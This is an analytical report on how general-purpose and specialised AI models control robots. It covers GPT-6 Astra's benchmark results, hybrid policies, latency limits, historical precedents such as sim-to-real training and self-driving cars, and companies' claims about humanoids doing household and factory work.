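A specialised policy has already learned much of what Astra lacks from demonstrations. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), researchers at the robotics company Galbot tested a hybrid of Astra and Physical Intelligence's smaller π0.5 policy. π0.5 proposed 50 movements at a time, and Astra either let the robot carry out the first few or replaced them with a short correction of its own.

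On ten RoboDojo tasks with five trials each, the hybrid succeeded in 48% of trials and Astra alone in 26%. π0.5 alone succeeds in about 16% on the same mix of tasks, according to its published scores. About 86% of the hybrid's movements came directly from π0.5, so the gain came from Astra's occasional interventions. The team deliberately chose mostly tasks on which π0.5 had done badly, which probably exaggerates the hybrid's advantage. Still, only two months earlier, Anthropic's models had made the policy they supervised perform worse.

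Astra alone beat the hybrid on ten simulated tasks from NVIDIA's RoboLab, most of which involved picking up an object and putting it somewhere. Astra scored 98%, the hybrid 92% and π0.5 36%. None of the policies had trained on these tasks, so in the hybrid Astra may have spent effort correcting poor suggestions. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab ranks policies much as a real-world benchmark does, so Astra's lead is less likely to be due to a quirk of the simulator. But results on such simple tasks are weak evidence of performance on harder ones.

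The clearest evidence of what each part contributes came from simulated kitchens, where the trained policy, π0.5, was better at movements it had practised and the general-purpose model, Astra, was better at putting them together in a new order. On single tasks from its training, π0.5 succeeded in 13 of 25 trials and Astra alone in 7. On combinations of tasks missing from that training, π0.5 succeeded in 1 of 25 trials, Astra alone in 14 and the hybrid in 9.

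Astra still could not manipulate objects within a hand. The Galbot team tested it on turning a cylinder between the fingers of a simulated hand, and compared it with a small policy trained for that one job by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The small policy kept the cylinder close to its target angle 77% of the time, and Astra did so 0.5% of the time. Astra mostly held the cylinder without turning it. Turning it requires some fingers to let go and move while others hold on, which Astra rarely managed.

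### The delay between movements

Most of these results come from simulators that stop the clock while the model thinks. The Galbot team measured what this hides when they had Astra steer a simulated humanoid through an obstacle course. At each call, Astra described half a second of motion in 1,625 numbers, and a trained controller tried to follow the description until the next call replaced it. The last attempt covered 30 seconds of motion and took 250 calls, averaging 39.86 seconds each:

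250 × 39.86 = 9,965 seconds, or about 2 hours 46 minutes

9,965 ÷ 30 ≈ 332

Astra ran about 330 times slower than real time, and the robot ended 6.5 metres short of the goal. A specialised planner took about 0.08 seconds per call and reached the goal in 13 seconds.

The measurements from July give a similar figure. A robot that needs 83 commands a second and receives 0.2 to 0.4 gets roughly 200 to 400 times too few. OpenAI sells a faster mode of Astra that runs up to twice as fast for twice the price, but Astra would still be about 165 times too slow for the humanoid. Astra's standard delay would have to halve more than eight times for it to keep up.

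Walking is an extreme case because the robot falls over without correction, whereas an arm on a table can wait for its next command. Zhou and colleagues measured 28 minutes per RoboDojo trial, more than ten times as long as a family of VLAs took, and about 8 minutes on LIBERO-Plus, roughly nine times as long. On real robots, a single attempt could last 20 minutes. A laboratory might accept that for an overnight experiment with samples that don't move, but few factories or households would.

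In 50 RoboDojo trials, adding a learned policy to Astra cut token use from 1.13 billion to 625 million. In the kitchen tests, however, the hybrid made more calls than Astra alone, because Astra had to review every proposal from the policy, even those it left unchanged.

### What overtook Astra

Williams noted at the start of October that Astra had led RoboDojo only briefly. By 9 October its direct-control entry had fallen to tenth. All nine entries above it used a policy trained on robot data. VPP2, a world action model, led with 32.26%.

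Astra did far better in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which let it write short programs instead of naming one gripper position per call. A program might locate a cup, move the gripper above it, lower it, close the fingers and check how far apart they stopped. If the fingers had closed on nothing, the program could try again without another call to Astra. Astra could use functions for moving the arms, reading the cameras and measuring objects, but had no ready-made function for grasping or placing and no learned robot policy. The image model SAM 3 outlined any object Astra named, and ordinary geometry turned the outlines from several cameras into the object's position.

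With this system, called PyRUA-Lean, Astra averaged 51.6% across the five task groups and solved 1,061 of the 2,100 trials, or 50.5%. The table compares this performance with the two earlier results, in percent.

| Task group | Astra, one position per call | VPP2 | Astra writing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5 | 29.5 | 45.8 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| Long-horizon | 8.3 | 37.0 | 48.0 |
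| Memory | 38.7 | 55.6 | 63.0 |
| Open | 31.0 | 4.1 | 64.0 |
| Average | 22.5 | 32.3 | 51.6 |

Si and colleagues also raised Astra's reasoning effort from medium to high, gave it notes on the tools instead of task descriptions, and added SAM 3 to help it see. The table therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from writing programs. The ninefold rise on precision tasks does fit Zhou and colleagues' depth experiment, since the new system measured positions that Astra had previously judged by eye.

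The programs almost always failed at some tasks that specialised policies do well. VPP2 pressed a button the requested number of times in 96% of trials, and PyRUA-Lean never did. Astra had succeeded in five of ten trials when it chose each position itself. Si and colleagues suggest that the feedback to Astra did not show whether a press had worked. Their system also built the tower in only 2% of trials and never inserted a key, which the best entry on the board did in 39%.

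Access to a VLA, a learned policy, still helped the program-writing Astra on kitchen tasks. Its success rate rose from 65.6% to 86.7% on simulated single-step tasks and from 20% to 39.4% on multi-step tasks. On RoboTwin's two-armed tasks, the VLA made almost no difference.

A RoboDojo trial took about 12.7 minutes, less than half the time Zhou and colleagues measured, and cost about $2.40 in computing. Smaller models may reduce the time further. Si and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, about the size of π0's backbone, by reinforcement learning on just 45 task instances. Its success rate on tasks it had never seen rose from 18.8% to 44.1%, higher than that of a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family without this training. The small model could call VLAs for the difficult movements, so it mostly learned to direct other software, but it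 picked up much of the skill quickly once the interface existed.

General-purpose models have kept improving on real hardware too, with GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubling its predecessor's success rate on XDOF's two-armed robot.

### What kind of jump this was

Besides leading on RoboDojo, Astra beat the specialised policies it was compared with on RoboTwin and RoboLab. In the Galbot team's tests, it also followed walking directions through unfamiliar buildings better than several dedicated navigation policies did. These teams used different simulators and interfaces, so a lucky fit to one benchmark is unlikely to explain its lead.

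For robotics as a whole, the jump looks smaller. The best policy on RoboDojo scored 8.8% in July, 19.3% on 10 September and 32.3% on 9 October, so specialised policies were already improving about fast enough to reach Astra's 22.5% within weeks. Part of that rise probably came from teams learning to handle a new benchmark. Astra's direct control advanced the record by perhaps a month. The 51.6% result departs much further from the trend, though nobody has shown that PyRUA-Lean works on a real arm.

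Astra's success seems to have depended on spatial judgement as well as a language model's understanding of instructions. Understanding instructions does appear to matter, since specialised policies fail open-ended tasks almost completely. But GPT-5.5 could surely work out which symbol completes a sum, and it still failed nearly every trial. It seems to have lacked the ability to judge from three camera images, to within a few centimetres, where the gripper should go. Astra could do that, and a few centimetres is about the accuracy needed to pick up a block. A moderate gain in spatial judgement can turn near-total failure into frequent success if the task requires more accuracy than the old model had but no more than the new one has.

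This reading is an inference, because no team has measured GPT-5.5's errors in the same way. It is consistent with Astra's gains in computer-aided design and in finding things on a screen, and with the way measured positions helped on precision tasks. If it is right, general-purpose models have crossed the kind of threshold that Amelia Michael's bypass argument depends on, and further gains in accuracy should make tasks with tighter tolerances possible. Those gains would help little with in-hand rotation or a moving conveyor belt, because Astra has to react in a fraction of a second and still takes many seconds to answer.

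## Earlier fast and slow advances in robot control

Before GPT-6 Astra, robot control had advanced suddenly in some areas and slowly in others. Between 2019 and 2023, policies trained by trial and error in simulators got four-legged robots across rough ground and beat champion drone pilots. In 2026, a humanoid ran a half marathon faster than any human has. OpenAI used the same kind of training to teach a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube, then closed the team. Self-driving cars took about 25 years to go from a cross-country demonstration to carrying the public without a human driver.

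### Training in simulation with randomised physics

Reinforcement learning, which shifts a policy towards the actions that scored well, takes far more attempts than a real robot can make. Researchers instead train the policy in a simulator, where falls do no damage and the computer calculates forces and motions, often for thousands of copies of the robot at once.

Simulators get details such as friction, motor delay and slack in the joints slightly wrong, and a policy trained in simulation can come to depend on those errors. The resulting loss of performance on a real robot is called the *sim-to-real gap*. OpenAI's Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues found a very large gap in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), where a five-fingered hand turned a block to one target orientation after another. Each trial ended after 50 successes, a drop or a timeout. One policy averaged 42.5 successes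 in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. A vision network trained on unvaried computer-generated images of the cube misjudged its orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on real camera images, about the same as the 126 degrees expected from random guessing.

The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*. Each practice run takes place in a slightly different simulated world, with every physical property λ drawn at random from a range:

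λ ~ U(φ_low, φ_high)

A policy that copes with all these worlds has a fair chance of coping with the real one, provided that reality falls somewhere inside the ranges. Too narrow a range leaves reality out, and too wide a range can make the task too hard to learn. Akkaya and colleagues therefore let the ranges grow during training:

1. Start with one simulated world, based on measurements of the real hand.
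2. Pick one property, such as the size of the cube, and set it to the edge of its current range. Draw the others at random.
3. Run the policy there several times and average its successes.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that edge outwards. If it is below a lower threshold, move it back in.
5. Repeat with another property, while the policy keeps training on worlds drawn from the current ranges.

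By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8) and the cube's weight from 36 to 158 grams. On the block task, a policy trained this way for about two weeks averaged 13.3 successes on the real robot hand, compared with 2.7 for a policy trained for as long with ranges set manually. Months of further training at a larger scale raised the average to 32.

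The policy also had a memory, which let it adjust to whichever world it was in. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds each. When the researchers wiped its memory partway through, it slowed down and then sped up again.

### Walking and drone racing

Before 2019, engineers mostly wrote the controllers for legged robots by hand, from equations of the body's motion. The best of these worked well, and Boston Dynamics had been showing four-legged robots crossing rough ground for a decade, but specialists had to design and tune each controller.

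In 2019 a group at ETH Zurich trained a controller for its dog-sized robot ANYmal in simulation. The group had first corrected the simulator's model of the motors, using recordings from the real ones. ANYmal ran 25% faster than its previous record and learned to get up after a fall. In 2020 it walked through mud, snow and loose rubble without using cameras, although it had practised only on rigid simulated ground. In 2022, with sensors that measured the terrain ahead, it climbed 120 metres up a Swiss hill in 31 minutes, four minutes faster than the suggested hiking time.

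Training also came to need much less computing. By 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia could simulate thousands of robots on one graphics processor and teach them to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. Walking robots therefore improved as much in reliability and ease of training as in what the best of them could do. The advance took about three years, and other laboratories quickly copied the method.

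Drone racing moved at a similar pace. In 2021 the fastest autonomous drones could beat expert pilots, but only with external cameras tracking their position. Two years later, the Zurich drone Swift raced with only its own camera and motion sensors. Its training took under an hour on a desktop workstation, and the team used less than a minute of real flight to measure the simulator's errors. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions, and its fastest three-lap race was half a second faster than the best human one. All the races were on one indoor track that Swift had practised in simulation, and a change in lighting could have disrupted its vision system. In April 2025, a drone from the Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a public competition in Abu Dhabi.

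### Humanoid running

Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who had led its robotics team, complained in 2021 that researchers had made simulated humanoids walk for years "but none of it works in reality" (*What could make AI conscious?*, Gradient Dissent podcast). Beijing held its first half marathon for humanoids in April 2025. The winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, and only six of nearly 20 teams finished, according to Flanders-China's *Humanoid robot outruns humans at half-marathon in Beijing* (2026). *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), from the state outlet China Today, adds that most robots needed an operator's guidance throughout.

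A year later, a robot built by the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds while navigating by itself. The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds.

| Runner | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest robot, 2025 | 2:40:42 | 7.9 km/h |
| Human record (Jacob Kiplimo, 2026) | 57:20 | 22.1 km/h |
| Winning robot, 2026, autonomous | 50:26 | 25.1 km/h |
| Fastest robot, 2026, remote-controlled | 48:19 | 26.2 km/h |

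Jones (2026) reported in *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon* that the remote-controlled robot did not win the prize because of the race's weighted scoring. About 40% of the robots navigated autonomously. One robot fell at the starting line and another hit a barrier.

Better control software can explain only part of a threefold gain in speed. Honor engineer Du Xiaodi told PBS (2026) that the robot had legs about 95 centimetres long, modelled on those of outstanding athletes, and a powerful liquid-cooling system. The field also grew from about two dozen teams to more than 100, so a faster winner was likely even without a new method. And the 2025 time was easy to beat, since an ordinary jogger would have won.

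Humanoid robots have kept improving over short distances. *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (Global Times, 2026) reported that one ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in August 2026, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. At the same games, another robot beat Bolt's time but lost its balance and crashed just after the finish.

### The Rubik's cube hand

OpenAI's hand started from a lower base than any of the running robots. A year before the Rubik's cube work, the team had taught it to turn a plain block. Akkaya and colleagues used existing software to solve the puzzle. The software listed the steps, each either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip of the whole cube, and the policy had to carry them out with the hand's fingers.

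The training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and simulated roughly 13,000 years of practice. In ten trials on the real hand, the best policy completed half of a difficult scramble six times and all 43 steps twice. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When the system estimated the angles from camera images instead, it never completed the full sequence.

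If every step were equally likely to succeed, a 20% chance of completing 43 steps would imply about 96% per step:

0.963⁴³ ≈ 0.20

The hand made nearly every move correctly but completed the task in only two of ten trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The performance was also hard to preserve. When the team reran its earlier block-turning policy unchanged, the average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0, presumably because the hardware and its setup had changed.

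OpenAI decided in October 2020 to stop robotics research, according to a company statement reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Disbands Its Robotics Research Team* (2021). The company said other approaches, such as learning from human feedback, gave faster progress. In the podcast, Zaremba blamed a lack of data. The team had expected to go very far with data that robots generated themselves, but he had come to think that pre-training, the method used on text for GPT-3, produced intelligence about 100 times more efficiently. He still believed in the team's approach, and said he would probably have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company. The project therefore stalled because OpenAI found more promising work, which is weaker evidence of a technical barrier than a decade of failed attempts would be.

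Zaremba thought robotics could revive with either a natural way to collect a lot of data or very powerful video models, though he expected such models to be huge and hard to run in real time. World action models now have much the same strengths and problems. OpenAI rebuilt a robotics team in 2024 and disbanded it again in November 2026 (Shao 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). At the start of 2026, its researchers still expected to build on Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The company now says that general-purpose models such as Astra can be applied to robots directly, and it has moved the researchers into its main research group. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took this as a signal that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". OpenAI is also under pressure to cut costs before a possible stock-market listing, so the reorganisation is only modest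 evidence about the technology.

### Self-driving cars

In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon team drove nearly 2,800 miles across the United States in a minivan whose computer steered 98% of the way, while people worked the pedals. Five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a US government competition in 2005. Google began its self-driving project, now Waymo, in 2009. Waymo opened a paid service in 2018, at first with safety drivers aboard, and began offering driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020.

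Engineers made driverless cars work by combining laser scanners, detailed maps, neural networks and years of supervised driving, rather than through any single method. Waymo expanded one city at a time. Once the cars were good enough, use grew quickly. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In September 2026 it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, although its cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove there (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

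Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes. Bloomberg's estimates, which Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduced, add up to roughly 3,600 cars in 13 metropolitan areas, with over 1,200 in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles. (Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities.)

Waymo reports that its driverless cars had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. It puts the difference at 55 crashes, which implies that three happened where about 58 were expected. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage over a broader category of crashes. It counted 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 (TechSpot,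 *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Austin was the exception, with a higher crash rate than that of human drivers (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

These figures help explain the 25 years. Human drivers would be expected to have 58 serious-injury crashes in 270 million miles, or about one every 4.7 million miles. On the 1995 trip, a human had to steer for about 50 of the 2,800 miles. A demonstration shows how a system handles typical miles, but before removing the driver, a company needs to know how the system handles the worst moment in several million miles.

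### Why simulation suited walking better than handling objects

To simulate a walking robot, engineers mostly have to model the robot itself. Its body stays the same, so they can measure the legs and motors once and correct the simulator, as the ETH Zurich group did. The other main thing to model is the ground, which a simulator can describe fairly well with a shape and a friction value. A robot that handles objects meets a new shape, weight and stiffness with every item it picks up. Even to simulate a single Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues needed 26 linked pieces with 66 degrees of freedom. They did not try to match the cube's physics accurately and relied on randomisation to cover the difference.

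Small errors also do less harm in walking than in manipulation. If a foot slips two centimetres, the next step can correct for it a fraction of a second later, but a plug that is two millimetres off jams. A drone in the air touches nothing, so a 1% error in its simulated thrust causes only a roughly 1% error in its simulated acceleration.

Randomisation works best when one cautious style of movement suits all the simulated conditions. Walking has such a style, which is to lift the feet high, keep the body low and step often. No single grip force will hold a wet bottle without crushing a raspberry, so a policy for handling objects has to work out what it is touching. Early walking policies could also do without cameras because joint and motion sensors gave them enough information, which removed the part of the gap between simulation and reality that comes from artificial images.

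### Manipulation compared with the earlier cases

Four conditions seem to separate the fast cases from the slow ones. The entries for humanoid running are the least certain because teams used different robots and methods.

| Case | Cheap, accurate simulation | Clear score | Failure is cheap | Few kinds of object | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walking | Yes | Speed, staying upright | Yes | Yes, mostly ground | About 3 years |
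| Drone racing | Yes, after correction from real flights | Lap time | Yes | Yes, gates and a rival | About 2 years |
| Humanoid running | Mostly | Finishing time | Yes | Yes, a road | 1 year from jogging pace to past the human record |
| Rubik's cube hand | No | Steps completed | Mostly, though tendons broke | Yes, one cube | Stopped at 20% |
| Self-driving | For the car, but not for other people | Only in part | No | No | About 25 years |
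| General manipulation | Not for contact | Only task by task | Depends on the place | No | Still open |

General manipulation meets none of the four conditions fully. Putting a dish in a rack can have a clear definition of success, but a home robot needs thousands of such definitions, and many chores, such as tidying a room, have no exact end point. Dropping a towel is harmless, but dropping a pan of hot oil could injure someone. Failures can be expensive even in a laboratory. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Astra's unsafe movements damaged equipment. On this evidence, reinforcement learning in simulation is unlikely to produce a jump across all of manipulation at once.

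Robot arms already do some manipulation tasks reliably, such as moving parcels in a warehouse. These arms make one kind of movement, their success is easy to measure, and they can usually try again after a bad grasp. This history suggests that a series of jumps in particular tasks, starting with those that tolerate error, is more likely than a single jump in everything.

The cube hand is the most informative case because it had a clear score, one object and failures that did fairly little harm, yet it still stopped at 20%. This suggests that accurate simulation is the most important condition, but it is only one project. In the Galbot team's simulated test, a small policy turned a cylinder, which suggests that the method may be able to produce finger skills for a single object, at least before accounting for the losses in moving from simulation to a real robot.

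### How much five cases can prove

Five cases are very few, and these are remembered because they ended in triumph or disappointment. A yes-or-no trait assigned by coin flip would match the outcomes of all five about once in 32 tries, so anyone who considered 20 such traits would have almost an even chance of finding at least one that matched by chance. The physics of contact independently supports the simulation condition, but the other three conditions rest more heavily on the pattern in these cases. The three fast cases also overlap, because walking and drone racing used nearly the same method and humanoid running borrowed from it, so they are weaker evidence than three separate successes would be.

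How fast an advance looks also depends on the starting date. Legged robots were hopping in American laboratories in the early 1980s, so counting from then, walking took nearly 40 years. Self-driving would look fast to someone who started counting in May 2023. In both fields, rapid progress followed a long period of slow work on sensors, motors and computers, which outsiders mostly didn't notice.

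The biggest reason to discount these precedents is that all the fast advances involved learning a narrow skill from scratch. Astra had already been trained on text, images and code before it controlled robot arms, and it did not need an easily run simulation of each task to pick up a block. Yet it still fails mostly where the earlier record would lead us to expect, in precise insertion, finger work and tasks where something moves while it thinks. General-purpose models may have removed the need to stick to a few object types and define a separate score for every chore, while leaving contact as difficult as before.

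## Robots at work and in company demonstrations

In 2026 five companies announced robot policies that they say can handle homes, tasks or robot bodies missing from their training data. If those claims hold up outside the companies' own tests, robots have begun to overcome their main weakness, difficulty with unfamiliar situations. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the systems, and robots doing paid work have so far advanced much less.

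### Videos, company figures and outside observation

A company video shows that a robot did something at least once. Figure's humanoid has loaded a dishwasher for four minutes with no human help, according to *Figure AI*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. Dream Labs is more open than most companies about how it made the clips in *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), which launched a policy from the team behind DreamZero. The company says that it chose which clips of simulated robots to show, and that it plays the real-robot clips at four or eight times normal speed.

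Long uncut footage is better evidence than edited clips because it includes the failures. In an hour-long Figure video, a humanoid sorted packages with over 95% reliability, at about a quarter of a worker's speed. Company-reported figures can be even better evidence if the company states how many trials it ran and what counted as success, although the company still chooses the tasks. The strongest evidence comes from people who don't gain from a good result, such as a reporter, a regulator, or a customer who has to redo the robot's bad work.

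### Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes

Figure made the most ambitious claim. In September 2026 the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and its chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of footage of its Figure 03 humanoid working in those homes. The robot ran a new policy, Helix 2.5, and its chores were tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels.

Figure tested its robot on household chores in 30 rented homes and gave no partial credit. According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese technology outlet 腾讯科技, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, pull the pillows and duvet into place and smooth them, or fold the towels completely and put them in a basket, depending on the chore. Figure used one fixed version of the policy for each chore and counted a trial as a failure if a person stepped in even once for safety. The robot succeeded in 237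 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). With that many trials, chance alone could move the result by about five percentage points either way.

Figure calls this zero-shot, but only the homes and objects were new, as it had already trained the robot on all three chores in other places. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry deny that the policy generalises at all.

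Figure's main comparison also overstates the new system's improvement. Pre-training raised the success rate from 9% to 56%, but the network without pre-training started from random weights and learned only from recordings of the chores. The older Helix 02 is a stronger baseline because it started from a finished vision-language model. Helix 2.5 is still a solid improvement on it, matching its success rate with half as much task data. Helix 2.5 also did this in 30 unfamiliar homes, whereas Helix 02 had needed recordings from the one place it worked in.

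The pre-training data came from Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. More than 90,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of recording every second, according to Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. That is about 50,000 hours a day, so Index would grow by a million hours, the size of Nvidia's whole collection, every 20 days. At that rate, hours of human recordings would no longer be scarce. Figure also reports that success rose predictably as it added more of this data, which fits the academic finding that human video mostly helps robots with unfamiliar places.

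Figure's robot was still slow at some chores. It tidied one room in about a minute and a half, trying again from a different angle when it missed the last item, but it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

### Teaching a new task with less data

Other companies concentrated on how little teaching a robot needs. Generalist AI built GEN-1 by pre-training on recordings of people wearing cheap sensors, with no robot data at all, and then gave it about an hour of robot data per task. The company published detailed comparisons for three tasks:

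| Task | No pre-training | GEN-0 (2025) | GEN-1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

These rows average 19%, 64% and 99%, the company's headline figures, so its claim of 99% success seems to be based on three tasks. Generalist says that not every task it tried reached that level, and that some jobs would need higher success rates or speeds to be useful.

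GEN-1 also worked for long stretches without a person stepping in. It packed over 1,800 blocks in a row, which a robot that failed 1% of the time would manage about once in 70 million attempts, so its block packing must be far better than 99% reliable, at least in that setup. Its run of 86 T-shirts is weaker evidence, because a 97% reliable robot would match it about once in 14 attempts, and the company chose which runs to show. GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's π0.

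Robots succeed less often when they get less teaching. Generalist's later model, GEN-1.5, averaged 83% on ten short tasks after ten training steps on five minutes of demonstrations, and 59% after a single demonstration. Skills from a single demonstration were also more brittle. The model could, however, combine two demonstrations that people had recorded separately. After one demonstration of unzipping a pencil pouch and another of taking money out of it, the model did both in one go and produced the movements in between.

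Skild AI, which builds a single policy for many kinds of robot, made a stronger claim in August for its S1 model. It argues that other systems of this kind mostly handle tasks that are short or in their training data, while S1 can learn unfamiliar tasks lasting up to ten minutes from one video. S1 succeeded in 66% of trials on such tasks, compared with 9% for an equivalent policy given written instructions, according to *Skild AI launches S1* (van Weelie, 2026). A video gives a robot much more information than a sentence does. Skild released no model, programming interface or paper with the announcement, so outsiders could not check the 66% figure.

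### Moving to a new robot body

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports transferring a skill from one robot to another. The company had recorded people using a small two-armed robot to fold laundry, and its new policy then folded T-shirts with two UR5e arms, which are heavy industrial machines with rather imprecise grippers. The company had other recordings from the UR5e arms, but none of folding. The larger arms have to move quite differently, so copying the recorded motions would not have worked.

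The robot succeeded 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Physical Intelligence then asked the people who had recorded the original folding data to try the UR5e arms for the first time. They averaged 375 hours of experience steering robots and succeeded about as often as the policy. This is one of the year's better-designed comparisons because it separates the difficulty of using the arms from the weakness of the policy.

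The same policy did worse on a task that nobody had demonstrated. Physical Intelligence told it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, and it completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The team then searched its training data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related footage in a public dataset. With collections this large, even the company that owns the data struggles to tell whether a task is new, and the same doubt applies to every claim that a robot has done a task it wasn't trained on.

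Dream Labs went further in October and sold access to a policy for robots it had not been trained on. Dream-1 is a world action model that anyone can rent from $3 an hour to control a robot with two arms and simple grippers. Twelve outside groups, including Hugging Face in Paris and the robotics company AgiBot in Shanghai, tried it on tasks such as folding a box or standing bottles upright. It also worked on the PR2, a research robot from 18 years ago.

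Dream-1 does not cover moving around, walking, fingered hands or whole-body control, according to *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The policy outputs gripper positions rather than planning the arm's whole path, so it may also fail near obstacles, near joint limits, or on arms with unusual proportions. It averaged 59% in Dream Labs' own evaluation, at about a sixteenth of the cost per attempt of Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's general-purpose models. For harder cases, Dream Labs sells extra training on the customer's own demonstrations, which suggests it doesn't expect zero-shot control to be enough.

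### Why demonstrations run ahead of use

As with the Rubik's cube hand, small failure rates multiply over a long job if one failed step ruins it:

20 steps at 95% each: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

50 steps at 99% each: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

A company needs about three takes on average to record a perfect video of the 20-step job, but the same robot will fail a customer nearly two times in three. To finish the 50-step job 99% of the time, the robot could fail at only about one step in 5,000. To be reasonably sure of that, a tester would need to see around 15,000 steps in a row without a failure, which would take more than 40 hours at ten seconds a step.

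If Helix 2.5 tidied rooms with 14 toys 56% of the time, its average success rate, it would put away each toy with about 96% reliability. The version without pre-training, which had a 9% success rate, would manage about 84% per toy, so errors per toy would have fallen roughly fourfold. To tidy 90% of rooms, Helix 2.5 would need more than 99% reliability per toy, which means cutting errors about fivefold again.

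This calculation underestimates the success rate of a robot that notices its mistakes. If the robot with 99% reliability per step catches nine in ten of its failures and retries once, it finishes the 50-step job about 95% of the time instead of 61%. Companies are therefore working hard on recovery. Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes giving its package-handling robot a short memory of its recent positions and a basic sense of force so it could correct a bad grasp mid-movement. But a second try only helps if the first did no lasting damage, so it works for a dropped toy but not an overcooked steak.

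A business mostly cares how often a worker has to step in to help the robot. GEN-1 packs a phone into its case in 15.5 seconds, or about 230 an hour if it never pauses. If it is 99% reliable and every failure needs a person, someone has to step in about every 26 minutes, so a worker who takes two minutes each time could look after at most 13 robots. At 99.9% reliability, someone would have to step in about every four hours, and the limit would be nearly 130 robots. A difference of less than one percentage point, which would not be visible in a video, can decide whether the robots save any labour.

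### Paid work

Rivière and Denain rated 11 handling jobs in February. Robots did only one of them, picking mixed goods in warehouses, as a routine commercial service. Robots had done three more reliably enough in laboratories to make real use plausible: sorting packages, folding laundry and tidying a bedroom. The other seven, including cooking, cleaning a kitchen and assembling furniture, were further from real use. The table shows some of the work Rivière and Denain found outside laboratories.

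| Job | Speed against a person | Reliability and human help |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading boxes from containers (Boston Dynamics' Stretch) | Apparently faster | Over 99% for warehouse work of this kind, but a worker has to bring the robot to the container |
| Folding towels and napkins (DYNA Robotics) | About 60% | 99% of over 200,000 towels passed quality checks |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs (humanoids at the battery maker CATL) | Equal, by CATL's account | 99%, by CATL's account |
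| Cleaning offices and campuses (Loki Robotics) | About a tenth when taking out the rubbish | People steered the robot remotely through many unusual cases |

The warehouse figure is the roboticists' estimate, so it is more independent than the companies' own figures. DYNA's work for ten commercial clients over three months is the best evidence of a learned policy holding up in daily use, but it involved plain towels and napkins of uniform shape. DYNA also ran a robot for 24 hours without human help, and it folded about 850 napkins with 99.4% success. That is about one napkin every 100 seconds, which is 60% of human speed only if a person needs a minute per napkin.

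A slow robot can still pay for itself, because one that works 20 hours a day at 40% of human speed does as much work as a person in an eight-hour shift.

The best-documented humanoid at work is Figure's, at BMW's car factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure 02, the previous model, worked ten-hour shifts there for 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 parts, according to Sacra's *Figure's Deployment Data Flywheel*. The parts went into more than 30,000 cars, or about three per car, which is a small and repetitive share of the work. The forearm and wrist electronics caused reliability problems, so Figure redesigned them for Figure 03, the current model. The factory now has 40 Figure 03 robots.

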